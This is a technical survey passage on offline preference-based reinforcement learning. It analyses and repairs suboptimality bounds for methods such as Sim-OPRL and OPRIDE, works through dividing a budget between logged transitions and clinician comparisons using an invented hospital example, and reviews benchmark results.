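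For linear rewards, $d_E$ is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor, a result that *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) also uses. For the million treatments, $d_E$ is nearly a million, although the logarithm of the number of rewards is only 14. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) treats the two quantities separately for the same reason. The number of functions in a finite class controls the width of the confidence set, while the eluder dimension measures how long uncertainty can persist as the learner explores.

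The repaired proof works with a query rule that measures disagreement in returns instead of probabilities. For a pair of trajectories, let $w_k$ be the most that two rewards in $\mathcal{R}_k$ can differ in the difference in return they give between the two trajectories. Suppose the learner queries the two candidates with the highest average $w_k$ and never readmits a reward it has ruled out.

1. After the last answer, the learner picks any policy $\pi_r$ in the candidate set as the reference. The reward term is then at most the average $w_K$ for trajectories of $\pi_{\text{off}}$ paired with those of $\pi_r$.
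2. Both policies were also candidates in every earlier round, and their disagreement has only shrunk. So in every round the queried pair had at least this much average disagreement, and the reward term is at most the average over all $K$ rounds.
3. Two rewards in $\mathcal{R}_k$ that disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ about question $k$ must also disagree on every group of earlier questions on which it is $\varepsilon$-dependent, with squares adding up to more than $\varepsilon^2$ for each group. Because both rewards fit the answers, the total over all earlier questions is at most $4B$, where $B = c\,\kappa\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)$. There can therefore be at most $4B/\varepsilon^2$ such groups without a question in common.
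4. If $n$ questions have a disagreement above $\varepsilon$, at least one of them depends on roughly $n/d_E$ separate groups. So $n$ is at most about $4Bd_E/\varepsilon^2$.

The average disagreement over $K$ questions is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{Bd_E/K}$, which gives

$$\text{reward term} \le c'\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d_E\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}} + c'R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

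apart from logarithmic factors. The second part allows for the fact that one simulated trajectory can differ from its policy's average. Using Sim-OPRL's original criterion, which measures disagreement in probabilities, changes only the dependence on κ.

The repaired bound is useful for linear rewards but gives no practical guarantee for the networks that Pace and colleagues trained, because it depends on the eluder dimension. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that this dimension grows exponentially with the number of inputs even for a single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks. It adds that the measure can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better for single ReLU neurons.

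### Asking where the values disagree

Yang and colleagues' method, OPRIDE, chooses logged pairs by their effect on value. It trains several reward networks on the answers so far, and then uses an offline algorithm to train a value function $V_i$ for each. It asks about the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

over all pairs of value functions. This is large if one value function favours $\tau_1$ much more strongly than another does. Uncertainty about a reward that no good policy would collect has little effect on these value functions, so the rule tends to ignore it.

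Yang and colleagues analyse a different version, which builds a candidate set, picks the two candidates whose relative value is most in dispute and compares trajectories from those two policies. With $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 4 bounds the expected suboptimality by a constant times

$$\underbrace{H\sqrt{\frac{C_Q\log(N|\mathcal{Q}||\Pi|)}{N}}}_{\text{dynamics term}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\kappa H\,d_E\log(K|\mathcal{F}_R|)}{K}}}_{\text{reward term}}.$$

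The dynamics term comes from Bellman-consistent pessimism, and $C_Q$ is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. The proof of the reward term sums the disagreements over rounds, as in the repair above, so it already includes the eluder dimension that Sim-OPRL's proof lacks.

Yang and colleagues argue that their rule needs fewer questions because optimal value functions often have a much smaller eluder dimension than rewards. That may be true, but the theorem does not show this reduction, because its $d_E$ is the dimension of the reward differences.

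The reward term also has problems with its constants. The restatement of the theorem in the appendix omits κ. The printed step from probabilities to returns would put $\kappa^2$ under the square root, but the repaired proof justifies the single κ by working with the likelihood directly. The printed $\sqrt{H/K}$ is also too small. The returns of sampled trajectories can vary by as much as $H$, so the standard inequality for such sums contributes $H/\sqrt{K}$ to the bound, which is about 4.5 times as large when $H=20$.

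### Coverage of the queried policies

A more serious problem, as noted earlier, is that the proof uses the optimal policy's $C_Q$ for every queried policy.

Suppose the coefficient is 2 for the optimal policy and 200 for both queried policies. The error bound for each queried policy is then ten times the optimal policy's. Yang and colleagues add four such errors to the optimal policy's error, but two of the four cannot raise the bound because pessimistic estimates never exceed the true values. The dynamics part is therefore 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 times the optimal policy's error, compared with five times in the printed proof.

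One fix is to replace $C_Q$ with the largest coefficient of any queried policy. Another is to exclude candidates that the logs cover poorly, though this may exclude $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Sim-OPRL avoids the problem because it simulates its trajectories in the same model it uses to compare the policies, so it never has to convert estimated disagreements into true ones.

### The analysed algorithm and the tested one

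The analysed version of OPRIDE also differs from the one that Yang and colleagues tested. It draws trajectories from policies acting in the true environment, which an offline learner cannot do. It outputs an average of all $2K$ queried policies, because the proof bounds the sum of their losses. Following this average means picking one of the policies at random, so the hospital might end up with one that the learner chose before the first answer arrived. The tested version takes its pairs from the logs, then trains one policy on the learned reward, with a lower discount factor where the value estimates vary most.

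The averaging is easy to avoid. The repaired proof for Sim-OPRL bounds the reward error of a single final policy, chosen for the best worst-case value, because disagreement among the remaining candidates never grows. The same argument works for OPRIDE if the learner stores its confidence sets and chooses its final policy the same way.

Restricting the questions to the logs is harder. Yang and colleagues give a separate theorem for this case, which adds a third term,

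$$\sqrt{\frac{H\,C\log(N|\mathcal{F}_R|)}{N}}, \qquad C=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $C$ compares how often the optimal policy visits each state with how often that state occurs in the logs. This term depends on $N$ and not on $K$, so extra questions cannot reduce it. Yang and colleagues omit its proof, describing it as the same as for standard offline guarantees.

Zhan and colleagues' coin-toss example, in which every logged patient got A once and B once, contradicts the theorem as stated. Every patient passes through the same states whatever the treatment, so $C$ is 1, and $C_Q$ is at most 2. All three terms of the bound therefore go to zero as $N$ and $K$ grow. But all logged trajectories have the same return under both rewards, so no number of answers can show which treatment to give twice. (With discounting, the returns stay equal if the first-round reward is lower by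 a factor of $\gamma$.)

The theorem needs a stronger assumption about the logs. Coverage of whole trajectories is enough. Ren and Xie's condition is also enough, and it requires a Markov behaviour policy, a reward that is a sum over steps, and a per-step ratio that takes actions into account. Zhan and colleagues' logs meet neither condition.

### Query rules from 2026

Recent work has also tried to reduce the computation needed to estimate uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward network on a few initial answers and identifies the main directions in which the weights moved. It then represents uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution over those directions alone. A Kalman filter updates the distribution after each answer, and the learner uses it to choose the next question from a fixed pool. This can reduce thousands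 of unknown weights to a handful of coefficients, but it helps only if some combination of those directions gives a reward close to the true one.

In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026) compare single actions. They ask an expert whether the current policy's action in a logged state is better than the logged one, starting with the states where the two actions differ most. They are concerned that the expert may prefer an action far from anything in the data. The offline algorithm would then raise its value estimate for that action, and the logs could not correct a mistake.

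To prevent this, they train a network on the logs to score from 0 to 1 how typical an action is for its state. They ask only about actions that score above the logs' average minus $n$ standard deviations. With an average of 0.90, a standard deviation of 0.05 and $n=2$, the method drops actions that score 0.80 or less. They also pull the policy more strongly towards the preferred action where the policy's own action is untypical. The filter and Sim-OPRL's pessimistic model have much the same purpose, which is to avoid questions whose answers the learner could not safely use.

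But the comparisons in this method do not measure reward error. The logs already contain rewards, and the expert is the value function of a stronger policy, which Zhou and colleagues train with an algorithm that continues learning online. The expert's answers reflect each action's long-run consequences, so they depend on the dynamics as well as the reward, and the split into two terms does not apply. The method also uses 90,000 comparisons, more than a team of clinicians could feasibly answer, though a program could. Zhou and colleagues support the method with experiments but do not bound its suboptimality.

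*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses its queries to collect new transitions. Starting from a fixed dataset, the algorithm finds the state whose value is most uncertain, takes an action there and records the reward and the next state. Each query adds to $N$ and can reduce the dynamics term, which queries in OPRL, Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE cannot do. In a hospital, however, this would mean choosing a patient's treatment partly to collect data.

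## What the offline algorithm determines and what the query rule determines

A hospital with a weak guarantee can replace its offline algorithm, its query rule or its data, and each change affects different factors in the bound. Suppose it uses model-based pessimism and asks clinicians about simulated trajectories of candidate policies. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its loss is then at most

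$$\underbrace{HR_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{dynamics term}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d_E\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}}}_{\text{reward term}}.$$

The reward term here comes from the repaired proof for Sim-OPRL but omits the smaller part that accounts for chance variation among simulated trajectories. Other methods replace some of these factors or add new ones. The table lists which component brings each factor into the bound separately from what determines the factor's size, because the two can differ.

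| Factor | Term | Why it is in the bound | What its size depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Dynamics | The offline algorithm learns $T$ from the logs | Logged data |
| $C_T$ or $C_Q$ | Dynamics | The offline algorithm extrapolates from the logs to the optimal policy | Logged data and problem |
| $\log\lvert\mathcal{F}_T\rvert$ or $\log(\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert\lvert\Pi\rvert)$ | Dynamics | The offline algorithm fits models or value functions | Offline algorithm |
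| $H$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $R_{\max}$ | Both | Errors accumulate over an episode | Problem |
| $K$ | Reward | The learner estimates $R$ from answers | Labeller's time |
| $\log\lvert\mathcal{F}_R\rvert$ | Reward | Many rewards could explain the answers | Problem |
| $\kappa$ | Reward | Answers reveal probabilities, not rewards | Labeller, problem and query rule |
| $C_R$ | Reward | The query rule takes its pairs from the logs | Logged data |
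| $\alpha$ | Reward | The query rule picks the most uncertain logged pairs | Query rule and logged data |
| $d_E$ | Reward | The query rule adapts to earlier answers | Problem |

The query rule affects κ through the length of the trajectories it shows. With a reward of up to 1 per step, showing five-step snippets instead of 20-step trajectories reduces κ from about 485 million to about 150.

The offline algorithm can also change the effective horizon, which would otherwise depend only on the problem. The practical version of OPRIDE lowers the discount factor where value estimates vary most, and Yang and colleagues recommend lowering it to between 0.7 and 0.8. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, while 0.8 gives a horizon of five. A shorter horizon limits how far errors accumulate, but the policy then gives less weight to later rewards than the hospital does.

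Some losses depend on neither $N$ nor $K$. In Ren and Xie's bound for OPAC, $m$ rounds of policy improvement leave an optimisation error of order $H^2/\sqrt{m}$, which only more computation can reduce. With 20 steps and a maximum return of 20, reducing this error to 1 takes about 160,000 rounds. The bound also has terms for function classes that only approximate the truth, including $\sqrt{HC\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the squared approximation error and $C$ is the per-step coverage ratio. Poor coverage therefore increases the error from a wrong model class as well as the error from having little data.

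The table omits the strength of the pessimism because the theory sets it through the widths of the confidence sets, but in practice the user has to choose it. Pace and colleagues multiply the dynamics penalty by 0.5 and the reward penalty by 0.1 in two small environments, and use 1 for both in a simulation of sepsis patients. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the exact theoretical values.

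### Changing the offline algorithm

The analysed version of OPRIDE uses Bellman-consistent pessimism, and its queries compare the two candidate policies whose relative value is most uncertain. Suppose the hospital keeps this query rule but replaces the set of value functions with a set of transition models.

| | Value functions | Transition models |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics term | $HR_{\max}\sqrt{C_Q\log(\lvert\mathcal{Q}\rvert\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)/N}$ | $HR_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\log(\lvert\mathcal{F}_T\rvert/\delta)/N}$ |
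| Leading part of reward term | $\sqrt{\kappa\,d_E\log(\lvert\mathcal{F}_R\rvert/\delta)/K}$ | the same |
| Main assumption | $\mathcal{Q}$ is complete for every candidate reward | $\mathcal{F}_T$ contains the true dynamics |

(Yang and colleagues print $H$ instead of $HR_{\max}$, which is correct only if the whole return is at most 1.)

The coverage coefficient and the complexity of the function class change, but every factor in the leading part of the reward term stays the same. These changes can make the guarantee worse. With 1,000 patient states and five treatments, a table of values and a deterministic policy have 6,000 free parameters in total (5,000 values and 1,000 choices), while a transition model has five million probabilities. The logarithm of a class's size is roughly proportional to its number of free parameters, so with equal coverage the dynamics term grows by a factor of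 about $\sqrt{5{,}000{,}000/6{,}000}$, or 29. As the comparison with Li and colleagues' rate showed, much of this increase comes from a loose general-purpose proof.

A transition model has two advantages not shown in the table. The learner does not have to refit it after each answer, and can use it to simulate the trajectories it asks about. Simulating them, as Sim-OPRL does, avoids the four extra offline errors in Yang and colleagues' proof.

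### Changing the query rule

Now suppose the hospital keeps the model-based algorithm and replaces random logged pairs with simulated trajectories of candidate policies. The dynamics term stays exactly the same. For a fair comparison, both reward terms should use the likelihood argument that gives $\sqrt{\kappa}$ instead of κ. They are then

$$C_R\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}} \quad\text{for random logged pairs,}\qquad \sqrt{d_E}\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}} \quad\text{for simulated pairs.}$$

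The only symbol that changes is $C_R$, which becomes $\sqrt{d_E}$, the factor missing from Pace and colleagues' printed theorem.

Linear rewards with $d$ features show why $\sqrt{d_E}$ replaces a coverage coefficient. Let $v$ be the difference in features between the two trajectories in a question, and let $\bar\Sigma$ be the average of $vv^{\top}$ over all the questions. The squared coverage coefficient for a new difference $v$ is $v^{\top}\bar\Sigma^{-1}v$. Its average over the questions is always $d$. A learner that keeps asking about the difference it is least certain about evens out the coverage, so no candidate has a coefficient much above $\sqrt{d}$. With random logged pairs, the coefficient has no such limit, because the optimal policy may differ from the reference in ways that are rare in the logs.

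With ten features, $d_E$ is about 10, apart from a logarithmic factor. The table compares this with the bounds on $C_R$ for 20 steps and a per-step ratio of 2.

| Coverage of the logged pairs | Bound on $C_R^2$ | Logged comparisons needed per simulated one |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.1 |
| Per-step ratio, additive reward, Markov behaviour policy | 20 | 2 |
| Trajectory ratio | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

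Simulation therefore improves the guarantee when $C_R^2$ is larger than $d_E$. If the logs already contain the right comparisons, drawing from them at random gives the better bound. This may understate the benefit of simulation, because $d_E$ accounts for the worst-case sequence of queries, which may never arise.

Pace and colleagues mention that simulation also lets clinicians compare synthetic patients without seeing real patient records, which hospitals restrict. This practical advantage is unrelated to either term. But only some offline algorithms allow simulation. A learner that fits value functions has no model to simulate in, so it has to take its questions from the logs.

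### How the logs affect the questions

A query rule based on candidate policies also depends on the offline algorithm, which determines the candidates. In the invented hospital, starting with treatment A is worth 0.88. Starting with B is worth $0.4 + 0.8s - c$, where $s$ is B's success rate and $c$ is its side-effect penalty. The true values are $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$. Suppose the learner knows everything except $s$ and $c$, uses the lowest success rate in its confidence set and considers penalties from 0 to 0.49. In each row of the table, 80 per cent of the recorded patients on B stabilised.

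| Records of B | Lowest success rate in the set | Penalties at which B is the better start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | none |
| 100 | 0.62 | below 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | below 0.12 |

With 50 records, B is not a candidate under any penalty, so the learner has nothing to ask about. With 100 records, it asks about B's side effects, but the answers can change its choice only if B has almost none. With 1,000 records, the true penalty of 0.1 is below the threshold, so a learner that estimates it accurately enough from the same questions will switch to B. More records therefore make the comparisons more useful, although $N$ does not appear in the reward term. The bound does not reflect this because $d_E$ and $|\mathcal{F}_R|$ describe the whole reward class, regardless of which policies the offline algorithm keeps as candidates.

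Logs can instead reduce the number of comparisons needed by ruling out policies. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that starts with $n$ demonstrations by an optimal expert and then collects comparisons while acting in the environment. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates the expert. It then builds a set of policies whose trajectories are distributed similarly to those of the imitation, with a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and asks only about policies in that set. Over $K$ comparisons, the total loss of the policies it tries is at most of order

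$$\sqrt{K\log\Big(1+\frac{K}{n}\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n\,d_{\min}}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability in the expert's visitation distribution. With $K = 100$ and $d_{\min} = 0.01$, raising $n$ from 100 to 10,000 reduces this from about 18 to 2.

The result depends on who produced the data. If the demonstrations come from an optimal policy, imitating enough of them makes the comparisons unnecessary. A hospital whose clinicians rarely prescribe the better drug could not use their records in this way, because the set of policies might exclude the one the hospital is looking for. Macuglia and colleagues contrast their result with earlier theory in which non-expert data gave online learning no statistical advantage.

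Restricting the questions to logged trajectories makes the reward error depend on the logs. The third term that Yang and colleagues add for this case comes from reward estimation, but it shrinks only with $N$, the number of logged records. In Zhan and colleagues' analysis of FREEHAND, the logs' coverage enters through $C_R$, which multiplies a term that shrinks with $K$, the number of answers. The same weakness in the logs can therefore look like too few records in one theorem and too few answers in the other.

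Sometimes the two datasets are the same trajectories. Pace and colleagues recover Zhan and colleagues' bound in the special case where the logs consist of the $K$ compared pairs, which gives $N = 2KH$. If the dynamics term is $a/\sqrt{N}$ and the reward term is $b/\sqrt{K}$, their sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\Big(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2H}} + b\Big).$$

With 20 steps, each new pair also adds 40 transitions, so both error terms shrink together and the hospital has no trade-off to make. Ren and Xie's bound also has this form, with a single sample size $n$ for both errors.

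### Comparisons that teach the dynamics

The attribution also assumes that clinicians' answers are about the reward. *RENEW* instead trains the dynamics model on judgements of physical realism, so its comparisons reduce the dynamics term. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each trajectory's return with its log-probability under the model. Training then raises the probability of transitions that annotators find more realistic.

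Learning dynamics from scratch through comparisons takes a very large number of them. In four small games and puzzles, models trained on a million comparisons matched or beat models trained on 1,000 observed transitions. If a transition costs 0.01 and a comparison costs 1, the transitions cost 10 and the comparisons cost a million. This exchange rate is rough because the models were not always equally accurate. On one sliding puzzle, the error was 0.01 with comparisons and 0.66 with transitions.

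Repairing an existing model takes far fewer labels. *RENEW* starts with an ensemble whose members were each trained on 500 transitions in a maze, then requests labels for transitions from states where the members disagree. After 1,600 labels, the model's accuracy in predicting transitions rose from 83.8 to 96.5 per cent in the smallest maze and from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent in the largest. Choosing the starting states at random gave 89.7 and 93.2 per cent. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, 100,000 labels from random starting states made the model worse, while the same number from states where the members disagreed reduced its error by about a third.

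The labels came from a program that knew the true next state, so the experiments do not measure how well people would label. *RENEW* is also meant for gross errors, such as walking through walls, and errors in a model of hospital treatment are usually subtler. Suppose a model gives treatment C a success rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.6. Both outcomes are possible. Under the method's formula, a clinician asked whether success or failure is more realistic would choose success 60 per cent of the time, which would reveal the mistake. But a clinician who picks the more likely outcome would choose success every time, whether the rate was 0.6 or 0.9.

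If a hospital uses both kinds of question, the bound must include a separate count of comparisons in each term. Nobody has yet proved how fast the dynamics term would shrink as realism labels are added. These labels are appealing because they can concern states that the logs cover poorly, where more of the usual records would help little.

### Turning the bound into a budget

If the comparisons are only about reward and the logs only about dynamics, a hospital can use the bound to divide its money. Let transitions cost $p$ each and comparisons $q$ each, and let the total budget be $B$. The hospital wants to minimise

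$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{K}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad pN + qK = B.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ contain all the other factors. At the best division, an extra unit of money reduces the bound by the same amount whichever dataset it goes to. One more transition reduces the bound by about $a/(2N^{3/2})$ and costs $p$, and one more comparison reduces it by about $b/(2K^{3/2})$ and costs $q$. Setting the two reductions per unit of money equal gives

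$$\frac{a}{pN^{3/2}} = \frac{b}{qK^{3/2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N}{K} = \Big(\frac{aq}{bp}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

With $a = 10$, $b = 2$, $p = 0.01$, $q = 1$ and a budget of 1,000, the ratio of transitions to comparisons is $500^{2/3}$, or about 63. The hospital should buy about 613 comparisons and 38,700 transitions. The dynamics term is then 0.051 and the reward term is 0.081, which gives a bound of about 0.13.

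Transitions receive 39 per cent of the money, and the dynamics term makes up 39 per cent of the bound. Rearranging the condition above shows that each dataset's share of the spending should always equal its term's share of the bound. If the dynamics term made up 80 per cent of the bound but transitions received 20 per cent of the money, the hospital should move money to transitions.

The bound is not very sensitive to how the budget is divided, unless the division is extreme. An equal split gives a bound of 0.134, compared with 0.132 for the best division. If the hospital planned for $a = 10$ and $a$ were really 40, its bound would be 0.284, only 8 per cent above the 0.263 it could have achieved by planning for the correct value. But spending only 100 on comparisons in the original example raises the bound to 0.23.

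Many hospitals cannot buy more records, so the dynamics term has a fixed value $\varepsilon_T$. To reach a target $\varepsilon$, the reward term must then be at most $\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T$, which requires

$$K \ge \frac{b^2}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}.$$

Pace and colleagues give the same dependence for Sim-OPRL. With the same $b$ and prices as before, and a target of 0.15, the required number of comparisons rises steeply as the dynamics term approaches the target:

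| Dynamics term | Transitions | Comparisons | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| 0.14 | 5,100 | 40,000 | 40,051 |

If the hospital has 10,000 transitions and can obtain 30,000 more, they will cost 300 and save 1,200 comparisons.

Records that cover the right treatments can be much more useful than the average record. If B's share of first-round decisions rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the density ratio for a policy that starts with B falls from 100 to 2. In the worst case, this reduces the dynamics term as much as having 50 times as many records would. The budget formula does not reflect this effect because $a$ is fixed in it.

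All these figures come from upper bounds with unknown constants, and the values of $a$ and $b$ above are optimistic. For 20 steps, a maximum return of 1, perfect coverage, both logarithms equal to 10 and unknown constants set to 1, the dynamics term has $a = 63$ and FREEHAND's reward term has $b = 16$. With these values, a budget of 1,000 guarantees a loss of at most 0.97, close to the largest possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.13 would require a budget of about 54,000.

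A loose proof can also lead a hospital to divide its budget badly between transitions and comparisons. In the earlier tabular example, Uehara and Sun's bound required 10,000 times as much data as Li and colleagues' bound, which makes $a$ 100 times as large. A hospital using the looser bound would buy about 22 times as many transitions per comparison. If the true value of $a$ were 10 but the hospital used 1,000, it would buy only 69 comparisons, and the bound calculated with the true value would be 0.27 instead of 0.13.

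A pilot study could replace some of these constants with measurements. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) takes this approach to dividing a budget between two kinds of human label. It uses a small labelled sample to derive a rule that sets each item's probability of receiving each kind of label to minimise the variance of the final estimate. A hospital could similarly measure how fast its dynamics and reward models improve on held-out data as it adds transitions and comparisons. The pilot would not measure $C_T$ or $C_R$, however, because both depend on the size of the errors on the optimal policy's trajectories, and the held-out data come from the behaviour policy.

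## Testing the bounds in experiments and finding the dominant error

A bound with unknown constants can't show how much of a policy's actual loss comes from dynamics error and how much from reward error. In a simulator, researchers know the true $T$ and $R$, so they can correct one error at a time and measure how much the policy improves.

### A diagnostic procedure

Four tests help to locate the error:

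1. Train a policy in the learned model with the true reward. Apart from failures of the training itself, its loss in the true environment comes from the dynamics.
2. Train a policy in the true environment with the learned reward. Its loss comes from the reward.
3. Run the offline algorithm with rewards of zero, with random rewards and with the true rewards negated. If the resulting policies still do well, the reward hardly matters on this dataset.
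4. Compare the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error on held-out data. If the two do not rise and fall together, the penalty falls on the wrong states and actions.

The invented hospital example shows how to interpret the results of correcting one error at a time. Treatment B has a true success rate of 0.8 and a true side-effect penalty of 0.1, and starting with A instead of B lowers the expected return by 0.06. The learner uses its estimates without adjusting them for uncertainty.

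| Estimated success rate | Estimated penalty | Loss with true reward, learned dynamics | Loss with learned reward, true dynamics | Loss with both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

If only one estimate is wrong, the tests show which one, so the hospital knows whether to buy records or comparisons. If both are wrong, with estimates of 0.70 and 0.20, either mistake alone makes the learner choose A, so correcting just one gains nothing. With 0.75 and 0.14, the mistakes do harm only together, so correcting either one would recover the whole 0.06.

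The errors cancel with 0.70 and 0.05. Correcting the penalty would then raise the loss from 0 to 0.06, so a hospital that judged its comparisons by the policy's results would conclude that the comparisons had done harm. The losses from the two tests need not add up to the total loss, so an experiment should report both losses and the total.

A real hospital knows neither the true reward nor the true dynamics, so it cannot run the first two tests. It can still train policies with zero, random and negated rewards and see which treatments they recommend. If even a negated reward leads to the same treatments, the logs and the penalty determine the policy, and collecting more comparisons would change it little.

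The hospital can also check its models against held-out records, but their average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the policy will perform. In a small test problem, Pace and colleagues measured the dynamics model's accuracy over all possible transitions and the reward model's accuracy over random pairs of trajectories. Both models were most accurate when the logs were diverse and of medium quality. But the learner needed the fewest comparisons when the logs were close to optimal, because accuracy then mattered mainly along the path the optimal policy takes.

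### Sim-OPRL: comparisons needed to reach a target

Pace and colleagues run the first diagnostic test as a baseline by training a policy in the learned model with the true reward. They mainly measure how many comparisons a learner needs to come within 20 points of the optimal policy, with returns scaled from 0 to 100. They compare Sim-OPRL, which collects comparisons of simulated trajectories from candidate policies, with two versions of OPRL, which uses comparisons of logged pairs. They also adapt Chen and colleagues' online method, which collects comparisons of trajectories from the true environment and improves its dynamics model as it collects them. The results are averages over six runs.

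| Environment | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The Star MDP is a toy problem with five states, three-step episodes and 40 logged trajectories. Pace and colleagues use it to illustrate a weakness of logged pairs. Every logged trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward, so that reward largely cancels out of each comparison and the learner's estimate of it improves slowly. Sim-OPRL can simulate a trajectory that avoids the state and request a comparison that includes that trajectory. The eightfold reduction in comparisons therefore demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how much simulation helps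 in general. In the next three environments, querying the most uncertain logged pairs took only 1.3 to 1.4 times as many comparisons as Sim-OPRL.

The sepsis simulator is closer to real hospital care. It has 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of three treatments, and the reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if they die. In this simulator, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as uncertainty sampling, but three times as many as the online method.

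Some of the gap to the online method is probably due to dynamics error. In the budget formula, the number of comparisons grows as $1/(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target loss and $\varepsilon_T$ is the dynamics term. If the online method had no dynamics error and the constants were the same, a threefold difference in comparisons would mean that $\varepsilon_T$ is about 8 of the 20 points of loss allowed. This is a rough guess, since the online method's model is not perfect either.

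Pace and colleagues also do not report how well imitation does on the sepsis and gridworld tasks. In both cases the logs came from a nearly optimal policy with 10 per cent noise, so a learner that copied them might come close to the target without making any queries. HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward, is a harder test because the logs came from a random policy.

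### Removing pessimism and optimism

In the Star MDP, Pace and colleagues also removed parts of Sim-OPRL one at a time. Returns fell when they chose the final policy without accounting for uncertainty, simulated queries without pessimism about the dynamics, or based queries on any two candidate policies instead of the two whose comparison was most uncertain.

These results agree with the theory, but they come from one toy problem with a state that the logs contain no example of reaching. A pessimistic learner avoids that state even when it is given the true reward. Removing pessimism from the final policy removed the dynamics and reward penalties together, so the experiment does not show which of them the learner needed.

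### Better data or better questions?

In the Star MDP, Pace and colleagues found that both Sim-OPRL and uncertainty sampling needed many more comparisons when the logs were small, as the bound predicts. Both methods also needed more comparisons when the logs came from a worse policy. A fully optimal dataset was an exception to this second pattern, because every trajectory was the same and the learner had almost nothing to compare.

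The HalfCheetah results show how improving the data compares with improving the questions. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" data add trajectories from an expert.

| Logged data | Comparisons needed: random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Score after 30 comparisons: random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 17 | 47 | 49 |
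| Medium | 63 | 49 | 36 | 43 | 63 | 69 |
| Medium-expert | 47 | 45 | 30 | 57 | 72 | 80 |

The dataset and the choice of questions mattered about equally. With 30 comparisons on the random data, replacing random questions with Sim-OPRL's raised the score by 32 points. Keeping Sim-OPRL and replacing the random data with medium-expert data raised it by another 31. Random questions on the best dataset needed slightly fewer comparisons to reach the target than Sim-OPRL did on the worst dataset.

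On the random data, choosing uncertain pairs accounted for 30 of the 32 points and simulation for the other 2. On the medium-expert data, simulation added 8. The bounds suggest the opposite pattern, with simulation helping most where the logs cover the optimal policy poorly. The results may differ because a better dynamics model produces more relevant questions, an effect the reward term leaves out. However, the scores have confidence intervals of 6 to 10 points either way, so the observed pattern may not be real.

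Pace and colleagues attribute the lower scores on poor data to the dynamics model. To confirm this, they would need to train a policy with the true reward on each of the three datasets, but they do not report that baseline for the two better datasets.

### OPRIDE: ten comparisons per task

Yang and colleagues allowed each learner only ten comparisons, each between two 50-step segments of logged behaviour. They tested OPRIDE, which chooses comparisons where estimated values disagree, on simulated tasks from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, and AntMaze, where a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. Each Meta-World task had 1,000 logged trajectories. A scripted controller with added noise produced 50 of them, and a version that took random actions 80 per cent of the time produced the rest. All the methods used the same offline algorithm for the final policy, and the scores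 are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Meta-World, ten tasks | AntMaze, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| Information-directed reward learning | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

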